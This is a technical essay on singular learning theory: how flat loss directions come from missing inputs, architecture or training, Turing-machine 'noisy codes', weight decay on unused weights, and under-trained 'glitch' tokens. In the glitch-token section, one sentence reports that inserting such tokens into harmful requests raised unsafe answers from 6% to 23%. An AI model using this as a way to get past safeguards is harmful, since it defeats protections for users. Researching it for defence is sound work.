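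Sloppy inputs can also greatly increase the amount of data needed before the exact coefficient applies. With a prior precision of 1, the most weakly curved direction in the table starts to add noticeably to a Bayesian learner's complexity penalty after about 20,000 examples at c = 0.1 and about 400 million at c = 0.2. With much less data, the penalty grows more slowly than the exact coefficient implies, and a sloppy spectrum does limit effective capacity in the sense Chaudhari and colleagues intend.

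## Whether such flatness says anything about what a network learned

The three views differ first on whether flatness caused by the data counts as something the network learned. For first-layer weights that act only on missing input dimensions, it does not, whichever view we take.

### Flat directions that every solution shares

Moving the first-layer weights in a direction orthogonal to all the inputs does not change the loss, whatever the values of the weights. These directions are as flat at random initialisation as at the end of training, so training cannot have produced their flatness.

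Such directions also can't explain why training reaches one solution instead of another on the same data, because they add nothing to any solution's LLC. If the prior is Gaussian with the same variance for every weight, they multiply every solution's probability by the same factor, so the relative probabilities don't change. They don't steer gradient descent toward any particular solution either, because the gradient along them is always zero.

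*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that has directions of this kind. The networks add two numbers modulo a prime p. Each input has two blocks of p entries, one block per number, with a single 1 in each block to mark the number and 0s elsewhere. The entries of each block sum to 1, so every input is perpendicular to the vector with 1 throughout the first block and −1 throughout the second. A network with K hidden neurons therefore has at least K free directions.

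In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Cullen and colleagues explain this as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising solution with a lower LLC. Both solutions have these K free directions, so the directions don't account for any of the difference in LLC.

Symmetries of the architecture cancel in a similar way. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks with polynomial activation functions. Under certain conditions on the solution, the learning coefficient is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry group. The symmetries therefore lower the coefficient by the same amount at every solution that meets these conditions.

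Missing inputs can still change how two solutions compare, because they would have constrained one solution more than the other. Take the model f(x) = b(a·x), where a is a vector with 100 entries, b is a number, and the target is always zero. One solution has b = 0 and a random a. Near it, the loss is quadratic in b alone, so λ = 1/2. Another solution has a = 0 and b = 1. Near it, the loss is quadratic in the components of a along the r directions that the inputs span, so λ = r/2.

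Reducing r from 100 to 20 lowers the second coefficient from 50 to 10. The first stays at 1/2 because setting b to zero already freed all of a. The posterior still favours b = 0, but the gap between the coefficients shrinks from 49.5 to 9.5. On the 20-dimensional data, both solutions have the same 80 free directions from missing inputs, so the remaining gap comes entirely from the other 20 dimensions.

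### Programs with noisy instructions

Beyond the first layer, whether the data leave a weight unused depends on the other weights, so this flatness can differ between solutions. It could therefore affect which solution the posterior favours. It may also reflect how the network computes its answers, but this is hard to check because researchers rarely know which algorithm a neural network runs. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) studies the same kind of geometry for Turing machines, whose programs are known completely.

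A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one cell at a time, and an internal state. Its program is a table. For each combination of symbol and state, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays.

To let programs vary continuously, Murfet and Troiani replace each of these instructions with a probability distribution over possible instructions, and call the result a noisy code. A universal machine, which can run any program of this size, simulates the noisy code for a fixed number of steps, drawing a fresh sample every time it needs an instruction. An ordinary program is a noisy code whose distributions each put all their probability on one instruction. With s symbols and q states, a noisy code has sq(s + q) parameters.

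Near an ordinary program, each parameter wᵢ is the probability of one wrong instruction, and the program is at w = 0. An error syndrome records which samples were wrong during one run, and how. The influence function gᵢ(x) is the number of syndromes with exactly one error, of type i, that change the final answer on input x. This number equals the rate at which the probability of a wrong answer on x rises as wᵢ increases from zero.

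Murfet and Troiani work with a polynomial H(w), the average over inputs of the squared probability of a wrong answer. Near a correct program, it lies between two constant multiples of the excess loss, so it has the same learning coefficient. The probability of a wrong answer is zero at w = 0. If we differentiate its square twice, only the products of first derivatives remain:

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)].

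The Hessian of the behavioural loss has the same form, with output gradients in place of influence functions. For the program, the rank of the Hessian is the number of linearly independent influence functions on the support of the input distribution. If the program never uses instruction i on inputs in the support, then gᵢ is zero there and the loss has no curvature in the corresponding direction. A different program for the same task may use that instruction.

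### A machine that looks for an A

Murfet and Troiani's main example is detectA⁽⁰⁾, a machine that decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It has three symbols (blank, A and B) and two states (reject and accept), so its noisy codes have 30 parameters. It starts in the reject state on the first symbol and moves right past each B. When it reaches an A, it accepts and stays where it is.

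They run it for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, all equally likely. Of the 30 possible single errors, 24 never change an answer. The table gives the influence functions of the other six.

| Symbol and state | Error | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, reject | Accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, reject | Stays in reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
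| A, accept | Returns to reject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, reject | Accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, reject | Does not move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, reject | Moves left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these errors affect only the input BA, so their influence functions are multiples of each other. That leaves four independent functions, and the Hessian has rank 4. The direction for returning to reject after reading an A is strongly curved, which makes sense because a machine that has read an A must keep accepting.

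Murfet and Troiani call it remarkable that only four of the 30 directions have curvature. With six inputs, though, there could be at most six independent directions with curvature, whatever the program. We can find out how much of the flatness comes from the choice of inputs by adding more inputs and treating the machine's own outputs as correct. The machine reads at most two cells in two steps, so any longer string of As and Bs gives the same result as one of the six inputs. The only new cases are tapes whose first cell is blank.

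On those tapes, two more errors matter: writing an A over the blank, and moving right when the next cell contains an A. The rank rises from 4 to 6, and 22 errors still have no effect. Missing inputs therefore explain only two of the 26 directions without curvature. The rest come from the program, the two-step limit and the way the universal machine runs programs. For example, once detectA⁽⁰⁾ has accepted, it doesn't matter what it writes or where it moves, because every instruction for the accept state keeps it in that state.

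An automated search found a second machine for the same task, detectA⁽¹⁾. It erases the A it finds and moves left, so it reads a blank after accepting. Murfet and Troiani compare the machines on only one error, staying in reject after reading an A. This error has the same influence function in both machines. Applying their method to all 30 errors again shows that 24 have no effect and that the Hessian has rank 4.

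However, the 24 errors are not the same in both machines. In detectA⁽⁰⁾, returning to reject from the accept state matters when the machine reads an A, but not when it reads a blank. In detectA⁽¹⁾, it matters for a blank but not for an A. The inputs are identical, so this difference comes from the programs. The location of the flat directions therefore tells us something about the algorithm here, although the number of curved directions is the same for both machines.

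These directions are also less flat than those that missing inputs cause in a network's first layer. Suppose detectA⁽⁰⁾ writes a B over the A it has found, and its instruction for reading a B in the accept state wrongly returns it to reject. Neither error changes an answer by itself, but together they can make the machine reject the input A. If only these two errors can occur, the probability of a wrong answer on A is the product of their probabilities. H is then proportional to the square of that product, so λ = 1/2. Two completely flat directions would give λ = 0.

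More generally, Murfet and Troiani prove that if a machine gives the right answer despite any C errors from a chosen set of d error types, the learning coefficient for the corresponding parameters is at most d/(2(C + 1)). For the 24 harmless single errors, C is 1 and the bound is 6, half the value for a regular model with 24 parameters.

### How much of the geometry is meaningful

A program might sort its inputs into two kinds and have separate instructions for each. An error in one set of instructions then doesn't affect inputs of the other kind, so the Hessian entries that link the two sets are zero. Murfet and Troiani identify this pattern as the geometric signature of control flow. If the data contain only the first kind of input, the loss has no curvature with respect to the instructions for the second kind. Those instructions may still work, but on these data they look like instructions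 the program never uses.

In a question-and-answer appendix, Murfet and Troiani ask whether everything in the geometry is computationally meaningful. They answer yes in a formal sense, because counts of error syndromes determine every coefficient in the Taylor series of H. But their intuition is that this answer is too strong, and they note that a Turing machine's computational structure has no clear definition.

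The formal answer also covers directions that are flat because of missing inputs. A zero influence function correctly indicates that an error does not matter on the inputs in the support. It depends on both the program and the inputs, so by itself it is not evidence about the program alone.

They also explain why they assume finite support. In a fixed number of steps, a machine can inspect only part of its tape, so only finitely many input patterns can affect the result. The assumption is mainly for simplicity, and the support can be very large. This is a reasonable defence, but a finite support can still leave out patterns that matter, as with the tapes that start with a blank.

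The geometry also depends on the choice of universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running it. Errors in that part would have no effect, so the geometry would not reflect its structure. The universal machine is comparable to a neural network's architecture, which can also leave weights free to vary on every input.

### Tests for hidden layers

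In a neural network, we usually have to infer the source of flatness from measurements. Suppose a hidden layer has 50 units but its activations across the dataset span only 10 dimensions. The incoming weights of each unit in the next layer can then vary along 40 directions without changing the loss. The activations may span so few dimensions because of the data or because of what the network learned.

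The first baseline for this flatness is the rank of the inputs. If the network is linear and the inputs span 20 dimensions, 30 of the 40 missing dimensions come from the inputs and the other 10 from the weights. The rank of the inputs is a poor baseline for a ReLU layer, because ReLUs usually break linear relations among the inputs.

The same layer at random initialisation, given the same inputs, is a better baseline. In the linear example, random weights almost always give activations that span 20 dimensions, so a drop to 10 must have happened during training. The comparison also works for ReLUs. It shows that training reduced the rank, but not that the task required the reduction, since weight decay or the optimiser could have the same effect.

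We can also run the trained network on richer inputs. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) defines a network's batch functional dimension on a set of inputs as the rank of the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights. This rank is the number of independent directions in weight space that change those outputs to first order. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) takes the maximum of this rank over all possible sets of inputs. The difference between the maximum and the rank on the data is the number of directions that lack curvature only because of the inputs. For the earlier ReLU network with 5,500 weights, this difference could be as large as 4,000 on 20-dimensional inputs.

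The experiments in *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* suggest that the difference can be large in practice. The rank correlated with task complexity on training and test samples, but could reach its maximum on corrupted or highly random inputs. A low rank on natural data is therefore not enough to show that the network itself is redundant.

Adding more inputs may not raise the rank. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. According to *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, for most weight settings, d + 1 well-placed points in a region with d input dimensions already give that region's full contribution to the rank. Further inputs raise the rank only if they fall in regions that the existing inputs don't fully cover.

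The comparison with initialisation and the comparison with richer inputs are most useful together.

| Flat at initialisation | Flat on richer inputs | Likely source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Missing inputs | First-layer weights of a pixel that is always blank |
| Yes | Yes | Architecture | Rescaling a ReLU's incoming and outgoing weights |
| No | Yes | Training | Incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weights have shrunk to zero |
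| No | No | Training and missing inputs together | A ReLU that became inactive on all the data but responds to other inputs |

The ReLU in the last row is the closest match to an unused instruction in a Turing machine. Training turned it off, so its flatness is evidence about the solution, but the flatness lasts only while the data contains no inputs that would activate the unit.

The table gives only likely sources because both tests have exceptions. Some ReLUs are already inactive on all the data at random initialisation, and the result on richer inputs depends on which inputs the researcher adds.

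### Shirodkar's classification of dead directions

*Measuring Dead Directions* sorts flat and nearly flat directions in trained networks by their source. Shirodkar moves the weights a distance t along a candidate direction u and measures uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher matrix. If the loss rises as t²ᵏ, this quantity grows as t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, so its slope on logarithmic axes gives the order k. An ordinary curved direction has k = 1, and a quartic one has k = 2. The classification has three kinds of dead direction:

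- A singularity has a finite order, which the architecture determines. For example, if a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights have all collapsed to zero, the order is 2 for a ReLU and 3 for a squared ReLU.
- A gauge direction comes from a symmetry and has no finite order. An example is rotating an attention head's query and key matrices together.
- An input-dead direction belongs to a component whose input has stopped carrying information, so changing the component's weights has no measurable effect.

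The method's estimates were close to the predicted orders. Shirodkar measured 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07 in deep linear networks with three, four and five layers, where the order should equal the number of layers.

One of the gauge directions arises because layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, removes a dimension from the hidden activations regardless of the data or training. It subtracts the mean from each activation vector, so its outputs always satisfy one linear relation, up to a constant. Shirodkar confirmed this in DINOv2, a vision transformer, after fine-tuning it on CIFAR-100. In every block, the direction with the least variance matched the predicted one to four decimal places. The same network had no collapsed units, so none of the flatness identified in it came from learning.

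Gauge directions are present from initialisation, whereas collapsed units appear only during training. In a transformer trained on modular addition, the number of dead directions in one block rose from 188 to 562 across four checkpoints. The task did not change, so missing inputs alone cannot explain the rise.

The optimiser also affects whether units collapse. Shirodkar found collapsed units in a small network trained on a noisy target with plain stochastic gradient descent, but not with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. A collapsed unit may therefore reflect the optimiser as much as the task.

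The classification does not isolate flatness caused by the data. The most relevant case is a mixture-of-experts model with an expert that receives no tokens from one collection of text but would receive some from another. Shirodkar lists such an expert as input-dead, but found no clean example and left validation to future work.

The one input-dead block that Shirodkar measured in a trained network had a different cause. The learned gain that multiplies activations in the block's layer normalisation had fallen to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 in networks trained with other optimisers. This made the block's input effectively constant whatever tokens the network received. Shirodkar attributes the fall in the gain to the optimiser and weight decay. The block's estimated LLC was 0.4, against 17 to 756 in the other networks, even though the training data contained plenty of variation.

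The method also assumes that the inputs to the first layer have full rank. If we applied it to w₂ in the two-weight model, uᵀFu would equal s₂, which is zero at every distance t. By Shirodkar's criteria, w₂ would then count as a gauge direction, as a true symmetry does. Repeating the measurement on inputs where x₂ varies would distinguish them, because uᵀFu would become positive for w₂ but stay at zero for the symmetry.

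Shirodkar's results also give a reason not to use activation rank as a substitute for the LLC. Across networks trained with seven optimisers, the rank of the activations and gradients correlated only weakly with the estimated LLC of the MLP block (rank correlation 0.29). The network trained with stochastic gradient descent had low-rank inputs to this block but the highest LLC. The correlation rose to 0.82 when Shirodkar weighted each direction by ½h/(h + γ), where h is the direction's curvature. This is expected because the sampling estimator weights directions by almost the same formula.

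### What each view could accept as learned

Bushnaq and colleagues count linear relations among activations and synchronised ReLUs as internal structure. The tests for hidden layers would narrow this to relations that random weights do not produce on the same inputs and that persist on richer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues' later decomposition methods instead look for mechanisms that are necessary on some inputs but not on others. A weight that is not used on any input cannot be part of such a mechanism, so the removal view gives no reason to treat its value as learned.

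Murfet, Wang and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from comparing solutions on the same data, which cancels the flat directions the solutions share. Murfet and Troiani use the term structural Bayesianism for the idea that the posterior can favour some internal structures over others even when the predictions are the same. An instruction that one program uses and another does not could count as structure in this sense, even though its influence function is zero in one of them.

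On the view of Chaudhari and colleagues, near-flatness inherited from the input spectrum would not count as learned structure. It would be better evidence of learned structure if the curvature spectrum changed when the labels changed but the inputs stayed the same. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) distinguishes the sloppy directions that this view concerns from dead directions, along which the Fisher information vanishes at a definite rate.

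All three views are consistent with w₂ not being learned structure when x₂ is always 0. They differ more over a ReLU that training turned off on all the data. Someone following Bushnaq and colleagues could delete the unit without changing the network's outputs on that data. Murfet and colleagues would count its free weights towards the simplicity of the solution. The input spectrum alone would not predict these free weights. If a competing solution keeps the unit active, the extra flatness can help explain why the posterior favours the solution where it is off, even though the network has learned nothing about the inputs that would turn it back on.

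## What free weights do on inputs the training data never contained

On inputs outside the support of the training distribution, a free weight can determine the output even though it never affected the training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues expect weight decay to make such weights harmless. Murfet, Wang and colleagues would measure the network again on data that includes the new inputs. The capacity bound of Yang and colleagues covers only new data from the training distribution.

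### A new direction at test time

Suppose the two-weight model finishes training with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.7, and then receives inputs where x₂ has variance 1. If the correct output is 3x₁, having w₂ = 0.7 adds ½ × 0.7², or about 0.25, to the loss. If the correct output is 3x₁ + 2x₂, it adds ½ × 1.3², or about 0.85, while w₂ = 0 would add 2. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so the data provide no basis for preferring one value of w₂ to another.

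The same happens in a wider layer. Let u be a unit vector perpendicular to every training input, and let a new input be x + tu. The hidden units receive Wx + tWu. The training data constrain Wx but not Wu. In the earlier network with 100 inputs, suppose each initial weight had variance 1/100 and training never changed Wu. Each hidden unit's preactivation shifts by about 0.1t, up or down at random. The next layer has learned to respond to these units, so it can pass the random shift on to the output.

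### What optimisers do to free weights

On each example, the gradient for a row of W is a multiple of the input, so every step of gradient descent stays within the span of the inputs. Momentum and small random batches only combine the same vectors differently. Wu therefore keeps its initial value.

Adam, by contrast, can move weights along a diagonal free direction, because it divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the free direction is a coordinate axis, as with a pixel that is always blank, the gradient is exactly zero and Adam doesn't move the weight either.

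Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On all the training data, x₂ = 2x₁ and the correct output is 5x₁. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, and the direction (2, −1) is free because moving the weights along it doesn't change the training loss. The gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, so gradient descent starting from (0, 0) moves in a straight line to (1, 2). Adam cancels the factor of 2, so from the same start it moves both weights equally and ends at about (1.67, 1.67). The two models agree on all the training data, but on the input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs about 1.67.

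Decoupled weight decay, which the optimiser AdamW adds to Adam, also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηρ at each step, where η is the learning rate and ρ the strength of the decay. A weight that receives no gradient keeps a fraction (1 − ηρ)ᵀ of its value after T steps. The table uses ρ = 0.1 and compares a constant learning rate with one that falls steadily to zero.

| Steps | Kept with η = 0.0003 throughout | Kept with η falling from 0.0003 to 0 |
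|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻¹³ of the value | about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the value |

An ordinary penalty on squared weights shrinks free weights much faster under Adam, because the penalty is part of the gradient, which Adam rescales. At this learning rate, a free weight of 0.02 would come close to zero within a few hundred steps.

### The weight-decay reply

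Bushnaq and colleagues note that linear relations among activations might fail outside the training data, in which case weights that are free on the training data could affect the output elsewhere. They argue that weight decay should prevent this because it favours a small sum of squared weights. Rotating a layer's coordinates doesn't change this sum, so we can rotate them to separate the directions in which the activations vary during training from those in which they don't. Weights on the directions without variation don't affect the training loss, so decay should push them to zero. The network would then ignore any variation in those directions on new inputs.

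Whether decay has time to do this depends on the sum of ηρ over all training steps. At the settings in the table, a million steps is long enough for a weight that gets no gradient, but after 10,000 steps such a weight has kept most of its initial value.

Adam causes a further problem that longer training does not solve. In the example with x₂ = 2x₁, decay shrinks both weights by the same factor, and Adam restores the fit by adding equal amounts to both. The weights therefore settle near (1.67, 1.67) wherever they started, which leaves a component of about 0.75 along the free direction. Gradient descent with weak decay would settle near (1, 2), which has no component in that direction. The rotation argument works for gradient descent but fails for AdamW, because Adam's rescaling depends on the choice of coordinates. This example has only one direction of data, so the size of the effect in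 real networks is unclear. But hidden activations have no particular reason to line up with the coordinates, and the reply is most needed in hidden layers.

Even when weight decay drives the free weights to zero, the model ignores a new direction x₂ only by default. This gives the wrong output if the correct function is 3x₁ + 2x₂ rather than 3x₁.

Decay can also damage weights that store something useful. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes adding tokens for Indian languages to a language model. To train only the new tokens' vectors, the researchers set the old vectors' gradients to zero, but AdamW's decay still shrank the old vectors by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The training loss looked normal, but scores on English tests fell to near-random levels. The researchers then saved the old vectors before each step and restored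 them afterwards. These weights were not free, since a tenth of the training text was English, but decay acts the same way on any weight that fine-tuning data leave unused, and such a weight may hold something the network learned in pretraining.

### Tokens that never appear in training

Language models provide a natural experiment because their vocabularies can include tokens that the models rarely or never see in training. This can happen because developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller body of text. A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", an entry in GPT-2's vocabulary that causes strange behaviour in some models.

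When a token never appears in the training data, its input weights are free but its output weights are not. Its input vector receives a gradient only at positions where the token occurs, so it never receives one. Its output vector o produces the score o·h, where h is the model's final hidden vector. At every training position, the gradient for o is ph, where p is the probability the model gives to the absent token. Because p is never exactly zero, training keeps changing o to lower the score.

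If a model uses separate input and output vectors for a token that never appears in the training data, the output gradient doesn't affect the input vector. The input vector keeps its random initial value, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay. If the model uses one vector for both, the output gradient changes it, so the token's effect as an input depends on a vector that training shaped only to make the token unlikely as an output.

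In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used these differences to find under-trained tokens automatically. For models with separate vectors, they looked for input vectors with a small norm (length). For models with shared vectors, they averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused and looked for others pointing in a similar direction. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and confirmed a token if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt. The table gives some of their results.

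| Model | Vocabulary | Input and output vectors | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | Shared | 999 | 67 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | Separate | 993 | 14 |
| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | Separate | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | Separate | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | Shared | 5,117 | 3,161 |

Pythia has few such tokens probably because its developers built the tokenizer and trained the model on the same dataset. Models that reused a large tokenizer from elsewhere tended to have many more. To check the method, Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public. They found 191 such tokens, 175 of which were in the 2% that the method ranked most suspicious. The indicators also correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in training.

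*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes two later methods for detecting under-trained tokens. GlitchHunter looks for unusual clusters of token vectors, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's predictions most uncertain. *MUTANT* (2025) added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data and used their average vector as the reference for detection. It found far fewer under-trained tokens when the last 10% of the vocabulary consisted of multi-word tokens instead of more word fragments.

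### Whether decay removed these weights

The input vectors of tokens absent from the training data differ greatly between real models. According to Land and Bartolo, the first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so unused tokens could not be identified from the norms of their input vectors. OLMo v1.7 applied decay to these vectors, and the norms for unused tokens fell almost to zero. Pythia's training code applied decay only to weights used in the current step, which left the vectors of unused tokens small but clearly above zero.

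Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, searched 291 open-weight model repositories for input vectors with a norm below one millionth, counting only tokens that ordinary text can produce. They found such vectors in 67 of the 190 models with separate vectors and in none of the 101 models with shared ones.

They also checked the decay formula on the language model OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 251 of these near-zero vectors. None of their tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million training tokens, and 250 of the vectors had norms between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², which agrees with the total decay over the model's training run. The sample covers less than 0.01% of that run, so it can't establish that the tokens never occurred, but the nearly identical norms make that likely. The remaining vector has a norm of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ and may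 belong to a token that appeared very rarely.

OLMoE matches the prediction of Bushnaq and colleagues, but other models differ. The clearest cases are the 13 byte values, out of 256, that cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, examined four open models that have a token for every byte value. In all four, the vectors for exactly these 13 values still had the norms of untrained vectors.

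In Qwen3.8-27B, the reference norm for untrained vectors is 0.23, about a quarter of the median of 0.93 for ordinary tokens. The norm is about 1% of the ordinary median in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and exactly zero in MiniCPM5-2B. Zhang and colleagues note that weight decay may have shrunk the untrained vectors somewhat, but it did not remove them in Qwen3.8-27B. Each vector in that model has 5,120 entries, so the vectors for the 13 byte values contain 66,560 input weights that no valid text can constrain.

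### How models respond to under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo asked several closed models to repeat strings that were likely to be under-trained. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. Some replied with a different string and then could not tell it apart from the original, while others produced repetitive output. We might expect this if many unused tokens have nearly the same vector, whether because decay shrank them all to zero or because output gradients pushed them in the same direction. The model would then have little information about which token it had received.

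More recent models still have trouble with some tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. They called a token a glitch token if the model failed any test. This definition covers many more tokens than the under-trained ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, 11,733 tokens failed the repetition test alone, about 20 times the number that Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained in Llama3 8B. Most of these glitch tokens probably did occur in training.

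Tang and colleagues also tested how dividing text into different tokens affects a model's answers. When a prompt contained "fortawesome" as one token, the model described a fort-building game. When a space was added to make "fort awesome", it identified the icon library that the user meant. Their method gets the same result by changing only the tokenization, replacing the troublesome token with others that spell the same string. On questions about names, exact copying and code completion, the method raised average accuracy across five models from 45% to 68%.

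The researchers chose the replacements by testing which ones worked, which helps explain the large improvement. But splitting each glitch token into the two pieces the tokenizer had built it from also fixed 38 to 44% of them in three models, so the vectors of individual tokens explain many of the failures. Glitch tokens may also matter for safety. When the researchers inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23% of the requests, compared with 6% after the tokens were replaced.

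A vector near zero can also be harmful. In an ordinary transformer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden vector returns to a normal size after one layer. But Liu and colleagues found a serious problem in models such as Mamba, which replace some or all attention layers with gated recurrences. In these models, the current token controls a gate on information from earlier tokens. A near-zero vector almost closes the gate, so the hidden vector can stay near zero through many layers. Each layer's normalisation then multiplies the gradient by up to 1,000 during further training.

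The gradient can become so large that the usual gradient-clipping code overflows and sets every gradient in the batch to zero. During continued training of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu, this overflow discarded the updates from about 20% of steps. Some Telugu tokens had gone unused in the original training, and weight decay had shrunk their vectors almost to zero, as proposed in the weight-decay reply. The overflow occurred only when the new data contained those tokens.

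### What a low coefficient leaves out

When x₂ is always 0, a two-weight model with w₂ = 0 and one with w₂ = 100 have the same loss and the same local learning coefficient (LLC), but their outputs differ by 100 when x₂ = 1. A low LLC can therefore indicate a simple solution on the data used to compute it while implying nothing about other inputs. Computing the LLC under the behavioural loss on inputs where x₂ varies would show that w₂ matters there, but not which value of w₂ is right, because the LLC would rise equally for both models.

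A Bayesian learner has the same problem. Suppose its prior for w₂ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the correct output is 3x₁, and x₂ is always 1 or −1 at test time. The training data don't change the distribution of w₂ from the prior. A single model drawn from the posterior has an average excess loss of 1/2 from w₂, and averaging the predictions of all the models reduces this to about 0.10. Neither number shrinks with more training data, whereas on the training distribution the excess loss of the averaged prediction falls in proportion to 1/n.

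The theory still limits the excess loss when the new data contain only familiar inputs in different proportions. If the model can represent the correct distribution, its expected excess loss on any input is at least zero. So if no input is more than b times as common in the new data as in training, the average excess loss on the new data is at most b times the original, or about bλ/n. But b may be very large if a feature becomes much more common, and no finite b exists if the new data include an input that never occurred in training.

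*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* makes a more general objection to the theory. It argues that a low coefficient, which can result from parts of a network that no training example uses, need not mean a simple function. Its example is a polynomial with redundant weights, which it says favours a more complicated solution. According to the essay, the theory's guarantee is only as good as the match between the learner's implicit prior and the problems it will face. This is true for w₂, because the prior alone determines its value.

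A proponent replies to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the coefficient is meant to measure how complex it is to represent a given probability distribution with a particular model's parameters, not complexity independent of a model. This answers the polynomial example well, and it fits the lookup table of Lau and colleagues, which has a lower coefficient than the identity function. But the reply does not extend the coefficient to new inputs, because when x₂ is fixed at 0, every value of w₂ represents the same distribution.

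Some researchers who use the theory want to go further. Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT*, a post from an interpretability company, points out that the standard theory assumes independent examples from one distribution, which makes it hard to apply when the distribution changes. The post derives a bound for Bayesian learning without this assumption. Take any reference network from the model and a tolerance ε. Over n examples, the learner's total expected error is at most

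the reference network's total error + nε + C.

C is the number of bits needed to specify the reference network's behaviour to within ε on every possible input, not just on average over the training data. We calculate it by comparing the volume of all allowed weights with the volume of weights that match the reference this closely. For the two-weight model, C includes the bits needed to specify w₂, which the LLC omits when x₂ is always 0.

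The bound still applies after the distribution changes, but it limits the total error over all the examples and does not guarantee good predictions on the first new inputs. Training examples with x₂ = 0 can't reduce the uncertainty about w₂, so the error from that uncertainty may appear only when x₂ begins to vary. Goodfire also leaves open how C behaves in real neural networks and whether the sampling methods used for the LLC could estimate it.
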